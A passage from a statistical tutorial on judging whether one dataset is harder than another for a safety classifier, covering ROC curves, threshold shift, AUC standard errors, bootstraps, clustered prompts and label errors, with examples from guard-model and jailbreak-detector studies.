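In the two-normal example, which we will call dataset A, benign scores had a mean of 0, harmful scores had a mean of 2, and a badly placed threshold of 3 gave an accuracy of 57.9%. The same classifier scores a second hypothetical dataset, B, with a benign mean of 2.5 and a harmful mean of 3.5. The standard deviation is still 1, and half of the items are harmful.

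For B, $d'$ is 1 and the AUC is 0.760, compared with 0.921 for A, so the classifier ranks examples much worse in B than in A. But the threshold of 3 is halfway between B's two means, which maximizes accuracy on B at 69.1%. Someone who compared only the two accuracies would conclude that A is the harder dataset.

The ROC curves put the datasets in the right order. When both groups of scores are normal with equal spread, the curve is

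$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(d' + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. A larger $d'$ gives a higher TPR at every FPR between 0 and 1, so A's curve is above B's all the way along.

| FPR | Threshold on A | TPR on A | Threshold on B | TPR on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 4.83 | 9% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 4.14 | 26% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 88% | 3.34 | 56% |
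| 50% | 0.00 | 98% | 2.50 | 84% |

The two thresholds in each row are 2.5 apart because B's benign items score 2.5 higher than A's. Comparing the datasets at the same threshold would be misleading. A threshold of 1.64 catches 64% of harmful items in A and 97% in B, which makes B look easier, but it also flags 80% of B's benign items and only 5% of A's.

The default threshold of 3 puts A's marked point almost in the bottom left corner, with an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 16%. B's marked point is much further along its curve, with an FPR of 31% and a TPR of 69%. With the best threshold for each dataset, accuracy would be 84.1% on A and would still be 69.1% on B.

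### Four ways the curves can compare

If the two curves coincide, the classifier ranks examples equally well in both datasets. If the marked points also coincide, any difference in accuracy is due to prevalence. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about software that detects cars in laser scans. Even if a threshold rejects the same shares of correct and wrong detections in two conditions, the results can exceed an error limit in one of them because it had more wrong detections before the threshold was applied.

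If the curves coincide but the marked points don't, the default threshold falls in a different place among each dataset's scores, and the dataset with the worse results isn't harder. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a close example in *GPT-Sentinel*, using a detector of text written by ChatGPT. They removed surplus line breaks and typographic characters, such as curly quotation marks, from the training articles. On test articles cleaned the same way, one version of the detector had an AUC of 0.986 and wrongly flagged 9.0% of human-written texts at a threshold of 0.5. On the original articles, the AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.976, but the detector wrongly flagged 21.6% of human-written texts. The miss rate fell from 3.2% to 1.9%, as we would expect if the formatting had raised the scores of both human and ChatGPT texts.

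The same shift can happen when the dataset stays the same but the system around the classifier changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept an activation probe, its threshold and the test prompts fixed, and updated the language model whose internal states the probe reads. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the spread of the benign scores stayed the same, this rise would mean that the scores moved up by about 1.3 standard deviations. Yet the AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons. Because the prompts were the same before and after the update, the higher FPR can't mean that they became harder.

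One ROC curve dominates another when it is higher at some FPRs and lower at none. The dataset with the lower curve is then at least as hard for this classifier at every FPR, and harder at some. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett apply the same standard to two classifiers on one dataset, where one is better overall only if its curve dominates the other's.

If the ROC curve for one dataset is never below the curve for a harder one, then for any threshold on the harder dataset, the upper curve has a point with the same FPR and at least as high a TPR. At equal prevalence, the best accuracy on the easier dataset is therefore at least as high as on the harder one. The same is true of weighted accuracy, whether misses count more or less than false alarms. Real curves come from limited samples, so a small gap may be due to chance.

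The ROC curves for two datasets can also cross. Suppose that dataset C has the same benign scores as A, but its harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because C mixes blatant requests with disguised ones. C's AUC is 0.910, slightly below A's 0.921. But at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the classifier catches 63% of harmful items in C and only 37% in A. At an FPR of 50%, it catches 93% in C and 98% in A. The curves cross at an FPR of 15.9%, so A is harder if the highest FPR a deployment will accept is below that point, and C is harder if it is above.

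When two classifiers' ROC curves cross, Provost and Fawcett suggest combining the classifiers and using whichever is better under the conditions at hand. A moderation team can't choose between datasets in this way, because it has to deal with whatever its users write. If the curves for two datasets cross, which one is harder depends on the FPR at which they are compared.

One dataset often has both a lower curve and a badly placed marked point. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the first problem ranking collapse and the second threshold shift. They took two models that read images and text, trained probes on the models' internal states using one safety benchmark (MSSBench or VSCBench), and tested the probes on the other.

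Probes trained on MSSBench, with thresholds meant to give an FPR of 5%, flagged between 55% and 80% of benign items in VSCBench. New thresholds brought the FPR back to about 5%, but the average TPR across both models and both directions of transfer was then only between 6.4% and 14.4%, compared with 5% for guessing. Even when Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds using the test labels, this rose only to between 6.9% and 14.8%. The AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.67, so the probes had mostly lost their ability to rank unsafe items above benign ones.

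Thresholds set on VSCBench gave false-positive rates of 1.7% to 13.6% on MSSBench, fairly close to the target, but the ranking was poor in this direction too. A false-positive rate close to its target is therefore not evidence that the classifier still works.

Zhang and colleagues compare the transferred probes with probes trained on the benchmark under test. At the same FPR target, the probes trained on the benchmark caught 34% to 89% of harmful items. The upper figure is too high because 58.5% of MSSBench records share an image with a training record. With no shared images, the range was 30% to 41%, still far more than the transferred probes caught.

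Other recent work also treats the two problems separately. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) measures how much lower a probe's AUC is on closely matched harmful and harmless requests than on a broader dataset. It separately tests whether a threshold chosen on some of the matched requests works on the rest. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports both AUC and TPR at a fixed FPR for each kind of jailbreak, because a detector can have a high AUC but a low TPR at that FPR.

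### What error rates alone can show

We can't draw the curves without the scores, but published error rates still give some information. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the FPR and miss rate of three versions of Llama Guard on several datasets, including OpenAI Moderation (1,680 prompts, 522 of them harmful) and the ToxicChat test set (2,853 prompts, 362 of them harmful).

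On OpenAI Moderation, Llama Guard 3 flagged 9.2% of benign prompts and missed 21.5% of harmful ones. On ToxicChat, it flagged 5.0% and missed 50.0%. These rates imply accuracies of 87.0% and 89.3%, so accuracy was higher on ToxicChat even though the model missed half of the harmful prompts there. Few ToxicChat prompts are harmful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 87.3% accurate on that dataset.

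Llama Guard 3 had a higher TPR and a higher FPR on OpenAI Moderation than on ToxicChat, and a single ROC curve could pass through both points. We therefore can't rule out from these rates alone that the model ranks examples equally well in both datasets and that its threshold is stricter on ToxicChat.

To go further we need an assumption about the scores. If we again assume two normal distributions of equal spread, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$ gives $d'$ values of

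$$0.79 + 1.33 = 2.12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.00 + 1.64 = 1.64$$

for OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat respectively. The corresponding AUCs are 0.933 and 0.878. On this assumption, ToxicChat is harder for Llama Guard 3 at every FPR.

The threshold is also in a worse place on ToxicChat. If we care equally about the two error rates, it should be halfway between the two means, which is 1.06 standard deviations above the benign mean on OpenAI Moderation and 0.82 above it on ToxicChat. The actual threshold is at 1.33 and 1.64, so it is 0.27 standard deviations too high on OpenAI Moderation and 0.82 too high on ToxicChat.

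We can also estimate how much each problem contributes to the 28.5-point gap in TPR between OpenAI Moderation (78.5%) and ToxicChat (50.0%). If we raised the threshold on OpenAI Moderation until its FPR matched ToxicChat's 5.0%, its TPR would be about 68%. Roughly 10 points of the gap would then come from the threshold and 18 from poorer separation on ToxicChat. If we instead lowered the threshold on ToxicChat until its FPR matched OpenAI Moderation's 9.2%, we would attribute about 12 points to the threshold and 16 to separation.

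The same calculation for the two older versions of the model gives a less tidy picture.

| Model | OpenAI Moderation: FPR, miss rate | ToxicChat: FPR, miss rate | $d'$ on OpenAI Moderation | $d'$ on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 8.4%, 28.9% | 1.4%, 53.0% | 1.93 | 2.12 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.2%, 27.4% | 3.1%, 62.7% | 1.99 | 1.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.2%, 21.5% | 5.0%, 50.0% | 2.12 | 1.64 |

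ToxicChat seems harder for Llama Guard 2 and 3 but slightly easier for the original Llama Guard, even though the original missed 53% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat. The original's false positive rate on ToxicChat was so low that, under the equal-spread model, a strict threshold explains all the misses.

The scores themselves don't have to be normal, as long as some increasing function of them is, because applying that function doesn't change the ROC curve. This matters for guard models, which give many scores very close to 0 or 1.

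The assumption of equal spread is a more serious restriction. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* advises against comparing two conditions by a single-point $d'$, because the spreads regularly differ in memory experiments, which makes $d'$ vary with the threshold. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that in detection tasks, strict thresholds make performance look too good and lenient ones make it look too bad. The same error occurs with a safety classifier if harmful scores are more spread out than benign ones. In that case, the table makes ToxicChat look easier than it is, because all three models had a lower FPR on it.

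We can work out how unequal the spreads would have to be to change the conclusion. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of harmful scores divided by that of benign scores, and suppose it is the same on both datasets. The two operating points lie on one curve when

$$r = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}_1) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}_1) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}_2)}$$

and ToxicChat is harder whenever $r$ is above that value. For Llama Guard 3 the value is 0.40, and for Llama Guard 2 it is 0.51. The harmful scores would have to be about half as spread out as the benign ones, or less, for ToxicChat not to be harder. For the original Llama Guard the value is 1.30, so the ordering in the table would reverse if harmful scores were a third more spread out than benign ones, which is quite plausible.

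If $r$ differs between the datasets, the curves can cross and this calculation no longer works. We could estimate the spreads from more operating points on each dataset. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* describes how researchers obtain such points from confidence ratings.

The equal-spread model's estimates do not always match measured AUCs. For the ChatGPT detector, the error rates imply AUCs of 0.988 on the cleaned articles and 0.978 on the original ones, each within 0.002 of the value Chen and colleagues measured. But for the moderation model Laya, the estimate was about 0.10 too high. An error of that size would be larger than the difference between Llama Guard 3's two estimated AUCs. ToxicChat is probably harder for Llama Guard 3, but we would need the classifier's scores to be sure.

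### Curves for datasets the classifier has never seen

Max Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* plots ROC curves for six of its 18 datasets. Together, the 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), instructions hidden in emails or other material, and attempts to extract a secret password. The benign prompts include ordinary questions and company emails.

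Fomin trained probes on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. Fomin merged a very small dataset with a similar one, so there were 17 rounds.

The AUC over all test prompts pooled together was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the datasets were new to the probe. For three other language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. One likely reason is that a probe can learn to recognise the datasets. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe can label a prompt correctly just by recognising that it looks like a company email. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from the same internal states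 89% of the time.

However, some of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 that Fomin measured could come from pooling the datasets rather than from worse ranking within each one. The pooled AUC also depends on how malicious prompts in one dataset rank against benign prompts in another, and in the leave-one-out test those scores come from different probes. Suppose we pool dataset A from the worked example with a copy whose scores are all 2 higher. The AUC is 0.921 within each dataset but only 0.835 in the pool, because harmful items in A score no higher on average than benign items in the copy.

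In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in a similar experiment by computing the AUC within each dataset and then averaging. They built a simple activation probe and tested it on eleven collections of safety and compliance data. The ranking itself clearly got worse when they set up the probe without examples from the collection being tested, with the mean AUC falling from 0.849 to 0.728.

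Fomin also draws separate ROC curves for the six datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, and marks the 0.5 threshold on each with a dot. The AUC was highest for safeguard, at 0.994, and lowest for BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, at 0.655. The table also lists the accuracy a classifier would get by giving every prompt the dataset's more common label.

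| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy with one verdict for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95.3% | 63.1% | 95.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.5% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| jayavibhav | 49.7% | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| qualifire | 40.0% | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| deepset | 37.2% | 77.7% | 62.8% |
| safeguard | 30.3% | 96.7% | 69.7% |

BIPIA has both a poor AUC and a large threshold loss. A threshold low enough to flag every prompt would raise accuracy from 63.1% to 95.3%, so the loss is at least 32 points. That threshold would be useless in practice, and its accuracy is high only because BIPIA has so few benign prompts.

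The jayavibhav dataset has a similar accuracy for a different reason. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.73, but using the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by less than one point, so most of the errors seem to come from the ranking. The default threshold lowered F1 by 8 points on deepset and 17 on BIPIA.

The best reported threshold was 0.01 for deepset, for BIPIA, and for all the prompts together, where it raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. The true optimum may be lower, at least for BIPIA. The classifier's accuracy on BIPIA implies an F1 of about 0.77 at the default threshold, so a gain of 17 points would bring it to roughly 0.94, but flagging every prompt would give 0.976. Fomin probably didn't try any threshold below 0.01.

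Which dataset looks hardest also depends on the measure. BIPIA has the lowest AUC, but qualifire has the lowest average precision, 0.719 (average precision summarizes the precision-recall curve). Random scores would get an average precision of about 0.95 on BIPIA and 0.40 on qualifire, so average precision makes BIPIA look much easier than it is.

Fomin's comparison follows the four-step procedure except that the classifier isn't frozen. Each of the six curves comes from a probe trained on slightly different data, so a low curve could be partly due to Fomin removing the tested dataset from that probe's training data. The curves show how hard each dataset is for a probe that wasn't trained on it, which is worth knowing, but they don't compare the six datasets for one fixed classifier.

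The study also seems to contain a real case of crossing curves. Fomin set thresholds to give particular FPRs on the benign-only datasets and measured how many attacks of each kind the probes caught. The table compares plain harmful requests with malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools.

| FPR | TPR, harmful requests | TPR, instructions in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 45.8% | 24.3% |
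| 3.0% | 63.9% | 87.9% |
| 4.4% | 67.0% | 94.5% |

The hidden instructions are much harder to catch than the plain requests when the FPR is limited to 0.4%, but much easier when the limit is 3%. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probes caught 99% of the hidden instructions and 70% of the plain requests, so judging difficulty from that threshold alone would give the wrong order for a deployment that can tolerate very few false alarms.

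## How large must a gap between two curves be to count?

Datasets A and B have AUCs of exactly 0.921 and 0.760 because we invented their score distributions. With real samples, even two equally hard datasets almost never produce identical curves, so we need to know how large a gap could arise by chance.

### The standard error of an AUC

The standard error of an AUC is the typical amount by which it varies from one sample to the next. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give this formula:

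$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_H - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_B - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_H\, n_B}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the AUC, and $n_H$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of harmful and benign items. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random harmful items both outscore the same random benign item, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random harmful item outscores two random benign ones.

$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ account for the fact that the pairs used to compute an AUC share items. With 100 harmful and 100 benign items there are 10,000 pairs, but a single benign item with a very high score can put up to 100 of them in the wrong order. If the pairs were independent, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ would both equal $\theta^2$, and the standard error of an AUC of 0.92 would be only 0.003.

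We can count $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ in the data or use a shortcut that needs only the AUC:

$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

The table applies the shortcut to AUCs of 0.92 and 0.76, each measured on 100 harmful and 100 benign items.

| | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_1$ | 0.852 | 0.613 |
| $Q_2$ | 0.882 | 0.656 |
| Top of the fraction | 4.10 | 11.48 |
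| Standard error | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The shortcut assumes that scores follow exponential distributions. For two normal distributions of equal spread, the standard errors would be 0.018 and 0.033, so the shortcut slightly overestimates them here.

Two datasets with no items in common are independent samples, so the variances (the squared standard errors) add. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.020^2 + 0.034^2}$, or about 0.039. The gap of 0.16 is about four times that, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.24. Chance would hardly ever produce such a gap between two equally hard datasets. With 25 items of each kind per dataset, though, the same gap would be just two standard errors.

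Detecting a small gap between two curves takes far more data than detecting a large one. Hanley and McNeil calculate how many items each curve needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Distinguishing an area under the curve of 0.80 from one of 0.90 takes 110 harmful and 110 benign items per curve, while distinguishing 0.900 from 0.925 takes 960 of each.

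The smaller group limits the precision. The Polish classifier Baszta had an AUC of 0.72 for crime on 520 prompts, of which only 15 were not about crime. The shortcut gives a standard error of 0.056, and adding more crime prompts could never bring it below 0.054. The choice of distribution also matters more when the groups are this unequal. Assuming two normal distributions raises the standard error to 0.066, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.85.

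For Llama Guard 3, we estimated AUCs of 0.933 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.878 on ToxicChat. Both datasets are fairly large, so if these were measured AUCs, the gap would be almost four standard errors. However, the standard error does not include the uncertainty about whether the spreads are equal.

### When the scores are paired

Comparing two classifiers on one dataset is a different design. Both classifiers score the same items, so an unusually difficult sample tends to lower both AUCs, and part of the error cancels in the difference:

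$$z = \frac{\text{AUC}_1 - \text{AUC}_2}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_1 + \text{Var}_2 - 2\,\text{Cov}_{12}}}$$

The covariance $\text{Cov}_{12}$ measures how much the two AUCs rise and fall together. Suppose two classifiers have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.87 on the same 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. If the correlation between the AUCs is 0.8, the gap is 2.7 standard errors, but it would appear to be only 1.2 if we wrongly treated the results as independent.

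*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) gives the standard method for estimating these variances. The method assigns each harmful item the share of benign items it outscores, and each benign item the share of harmful items that outscore it. For the ten invented prompts in the first section, the harmful items get 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the benign ones get 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.84, which is the AUC. Dividing each list's variance by its length and adding the results gives a variance of 0.0192 for the AUC, so the standard error is 0.14. With two classifiers, the covariance comes from comparing their lists item by item.

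The normal approximation would give a 95% interval of 0.57 to 1.11 for the ten prompts, although no AUC can exceed 1. The approximation is poor for small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

A bootstrap avoids the normal formula. We draw a new sample of the same size from the existing items, with replacement, recalculate the difference between the AUCs, and repeat this a few thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of these differences is the confidence interval. For two separate datasets, we draw from each one independently, usually keeping the numbers of harmful and benign items fixed. For two classifiers on one dataset, we draw items and keep both scores of each item together. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two scorers of jailbreak attempts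 this way with 2,000 draws, and Mazzoni and Failla also used a paired bootstrap. With ten prompts, however, a bootstrap would not be reliable either.

Some comparisons between datasets are paired too. Chen and colleagues tested their ChatGPT detector on cleaned and original versions of the same articles, so a bootstrap should resample articles and keep both versions of each. Datasets can share only their benign items. Tehabsim and colleagues measured twelve families of jailbreaks against the same benign prompts, so one odd benign prompt affects all twelve curves, and a bootstrap should use the same draw of benign prompts for every curve.

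All these methods treat the classifier as fixed. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's test accounts only for the variation from drawing different test items. The test would therefore not account for the differences between the separately trained probes in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

### Lower at every threshold

A lower AUC is an average result. Saying that one dataset is harder at every threshold is a claim about the whole curve, and the evidence can be strong for the first and weak for the second. The TPR at a fixed FPR has a standard error of its own, which in large samples is approximately

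$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_H} + m^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_B}}$$

where $m$ is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The first term comes from the sample of harmful items. The second comes from the benign items, which determine where the threshold goes. The table compares A and B again, with 100 harmful and 100 benign items in each.

| FPR | TPR on A minus TPR on B | Standard error | Ratio |
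|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.0 points | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 37.9 points | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 31.4 points | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 13.6 points | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The AUCs differ by four standard errors, but the TPRs at an FPR of 1% differ by only 1.7 standard errors. These samples would therefore be good evidence that B has a lower AUC, but poor evidence that B is harder for a deployment that can tolerate very few false alarms.

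If we compare two curves at many FPRs and report those where the intervals happen to separate, we will find too many differences. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, so with ten independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses would be about 40%. Intervals along a ROC curve are correlated because they are computed from the same items, so the real chance is lower, but it is still more than 5%.

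A simultaneous confidence band is wide enough to contain the whole curve, or the whole gap between two curves, with 95% probability. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error equally among the points. For ten FPRs, each interval becomes a 99.5% interval and extends 2.81 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. The gap at an FPR of 50% would then no longer be clearly above zero.

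Bonferroni is usually too cautious because it ignores the correlation between neighbouring points. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) gives a narrower band based on simulation. To adapt it to two datasets, we could:

1. Calculate the gap in TPR, and its standard error, at FPRs one percentage point apart.
2. Resample both datasets a thousand times or more and recalculate the gaps.
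3. For each resample, record the largest deviation from the original gap at any FPR, in standard errors.
4. Use the value that 95% of these maxima stay below in place of 1.96.

If the resulting band is above zero throughout the range, we can say B is harder across that range. The range has to leave out the ends because all ROC curves meet at the two corners. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) also builds its bands over an interval that excludes both ends.

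Separate intervals are enough to claim that B is harder throughout a range of FPRs if we fix the range in advance and every interval in it is above zero. If the claim were false, B would not be harder at some FPR in the range, and the interval at that particular FPR must have missed the true gap. Separate intervals aren't enough when only some are above zero and we pick those out afterwards.

The widely used software package pROC (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) can calculate an interval for the TPR at each of several evenly spaced points and join the ends into a shaded shape on the plot. The 95% confidence level applies to each point separately, even though the shape looks like a simultaneous band for the whole curve.

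The package also includes Venkatraman's test, which adds up the absolute distance between two curves and checks whether chance could explain the total. In an example with two predictors of patients' recovery from a brain haemorrhage, this test found a clear difference (p = 0.004), but the areas at FPRs below 10% did not differ detectably (p = 0.8). A significant result therefore doesn't mean that one curve is lower everywhere, since curves that cross can also produce one.

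### How coarse the left end is

With 200 benign prompts, an FPR of 1% means that two are flagged. Each flagged prompt adds half a percentage point to the FPR, and the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the few benign prompts with the highest scores. If a classifier flags two of the 200, a 95% interval for its true FPR runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even if it flags none, its true FPR could easily be 1%. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 benign prompts.

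This uncertainty has a large effect on TPR because ROC curves are often steep at the left end. On dataset A, the true TPR is 28% at an FPR of 0.5%, 37% at 1% and 43% at 1.5%. With 200 benign prompts, each 0.5-point step in FPR is a single prompt. Two teams that sampled the same traffic could therefore report quite different TPRs "at 1% FPR" for the same classifier and the same attacks.

Real curves can be much steeper than that. For one jailbreak family that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-2, the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is 11 more false positives among 500 benign prompts. They estimate that a threshold set on 200 prompts for an FPR of 5% could by chance give an FPR of about 9%.

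### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that items are drawn independently, but in safety datasets they often aren't. An author may write ten templates and fill each with twenty topics, or a language model may produce many paraphrases of one request. If a template's wording raises the score of one prompt, it probably raises the scores of the other nineteen.

For a simple average, such as accuracy or TPR at a fixed threshold, $n$ items in groups of $m$ carry about as much information as

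$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent items, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With 200 prompts, groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 19. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on three language-model benchmarks with related questions. Taking the groups into account made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one, 1.9 times on another and 3 times on the third.

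AUCs have the same problem. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, simulated blood tests on 100 pigs, with six samples per pig. When samples from the same pig were very similar, an ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true AUC only 55% to 65% of the time. The interval from a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole pigs and keeps all their samples, contained it about 94% of the time.

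For a safety dataset, a cluster bootstrap draws whole templates or sets of near-duplicates and keeps every prompt in each, including both harmful and benign versions. If both datasets use the same template, drawing it should include its prompts from both. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, has 1,249 entries that come from 152 original records of agents at work, so its bootstrap draws from those 152 records.

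Ignoring the groups can make a result look far more certain than it is. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a filter that compares texts for similarity, using a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. If those replies were independent, the true FPR would probably be below about 1.5%. But on new request templates and source formats, the filter flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. The new material may have differed in kind from the old, and a cluster bootstrap on the old templates might not have revealed that either.

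A dataset can even consist of a single group. The jailbreak family with the very steep curve has 500 prompts that share one underlying request and differ mainly in the text added to it. Resampling those prompts cannot show how the detector handles other requests. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore applied the same attack to 850 different requests, and the TPR on Llama-2 was again about 11%.

A cluster bootstrap also needs a reasonable number of groups. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language-model training, resamples sentence templates and then the items within them, but warns that it has only three or four templates. Three templates allow only ten combinations, so the interval is itself very uncertain. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had 20 test recordings of an AI agent using websites, and resampled whole recordings instead of single steps. They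 note that with so few recordings, an AUC interval such as 0.327 to 0.647 is compatible with both chance and a moderate ability to rank. Adding more steps from the same 20 recordings would do little to narrow the interval.

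## What besides harder content can lower a dataset's curve?

If the gap between two datasets' curves is too large to be due to chance, the classifier's scores agree less well with the labels of the dataset with the lower curve. That dataset may contain texts that are harder to judge, but its labels may also be wrong or follow a different definition of harm. The curve also depends heavily on which benign items the dataset's creators included with the harmful ones.

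### Wrong labels

Suppose that a share $a$ of the items labelled harmful are really benign, and a share $b$ of the items labelled benign are really harmful. To compute the AUC, we compare a random item labelled harmful with a random item labelled benign. Both labels are right with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and then the item labelled harmful has the higher score with a probability equal to the clean AUC. Both are wrong with probability $ab$, and then it has the higher score with a probability of 1 minus the clean AUC. In all other pairs the two items are really of the same kind, so each has the higher score half the time. Adding these up gives

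$$\text{AUC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - a - b)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{a+b}{2}$$

With $a = b = 0.1$, an AUC of 0.95 becomes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1, or 0.86. Even a perfect classifier would get only 0.90.

When harmful items are rare, a few label errors can lower the curve. For Llama Guard 3, we estimated AUCs of 0.933 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.878 on ToxicChat. If the true AUC were 0.933 on both, label errors on ToxicChat with $a + b$ of about 0.13 would explain the gap. Only 362 of the 2,853 ToxicChat test prompts are labelled harmful, so about 46 wrong labels among them would be enough. Annotators would make that many errors if they marked about 2% of the benign prompts as harmful.

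Error rates of this size are plausible. In *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025), at least three people graded the severity of each of 200 chatbot responses. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yin and colleagues consider this comparable to the agreement in earlier safety datasets with only two labels. On an evenly split dataset with two labels, a kappa of 0.53 would mean that each annotator is wrong about 14% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. Labels from a single annotator would then lower an AUC of 0.95 to 0.83. With a majority vote of three, the error rate would fall to 5% and the AUC would be 0.90.

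If we know $a$ and $b$, we can solve the formula for the clean AUC. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning*, with errors they introduce on purpose. The owners of private labels flip a known share of them at random, and a central server computes the AUC from the flipped labels, then corrects it. For a safety dataset, we would have to estimate $a$ and $b$, for instance by having experts relabel a sample.

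The correction also assumes that label errors are unrelated to the scores. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) derives the same relation under the condition that mislabeled harmful items have the same distribution as the other harmful items, and likewise for benign items. Flipping labels at random satisfies this condition, but human annotators probably make most of their mistakes on borderline items.

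The ten invented prompts from the first section had an AUC of 0.84. If we swap the labels of one harmful and one benign prompt, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.2 and the formula gives an AUC of 0.70. This is also the average over all 25 possible swaps, though individual swaps can give very different results.

| Harmful prompt now labelled benign | Benign prompt now labelled harmful | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing email (0.97) | Bread recipe (0.02) | 0.48 |
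| Forged prescription (0.41) | Household cleaners (0.33) | 0.80 |
| Play script (0.18) | Python process (0.84) | 1.00 |

The prescription and the cleaners have middling scores, so swapping their labels lowers the curve only a little. If errors fall mostly on items that are borderline for the classifier too, the formula overstates the harm. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study errors that become more common as the true label becomes less certain. They prove that, under some further conditions, the ranking that is best on the clean labels is also best on the noisy ones. But no exact formula then converts a classifier's noisy AUC into its clean one.

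In the last row, the annotators labeled a harmless question about killing a process as harmful and a harmful request hidden in a play script as harmless. The classifier had made the same two mistakes, so its AUC rose to 1. Label errors can raise a curve as well as lower it. This is a particular risk when a model supplies the labels, because it may make the same mistakes as the classifier being tested.

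When a model supplies the labels, a low curve may also mean only that two models disagree. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts. Of these, 67,521 came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments from the web. They labelled a fragment harmful if its toxicity score from the Perspective API, an older Google moderation model, was above 0.5. That score was an average over the prompt and its continuation, but the guard models apparently saw only the prompt.

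### A different definition of harm

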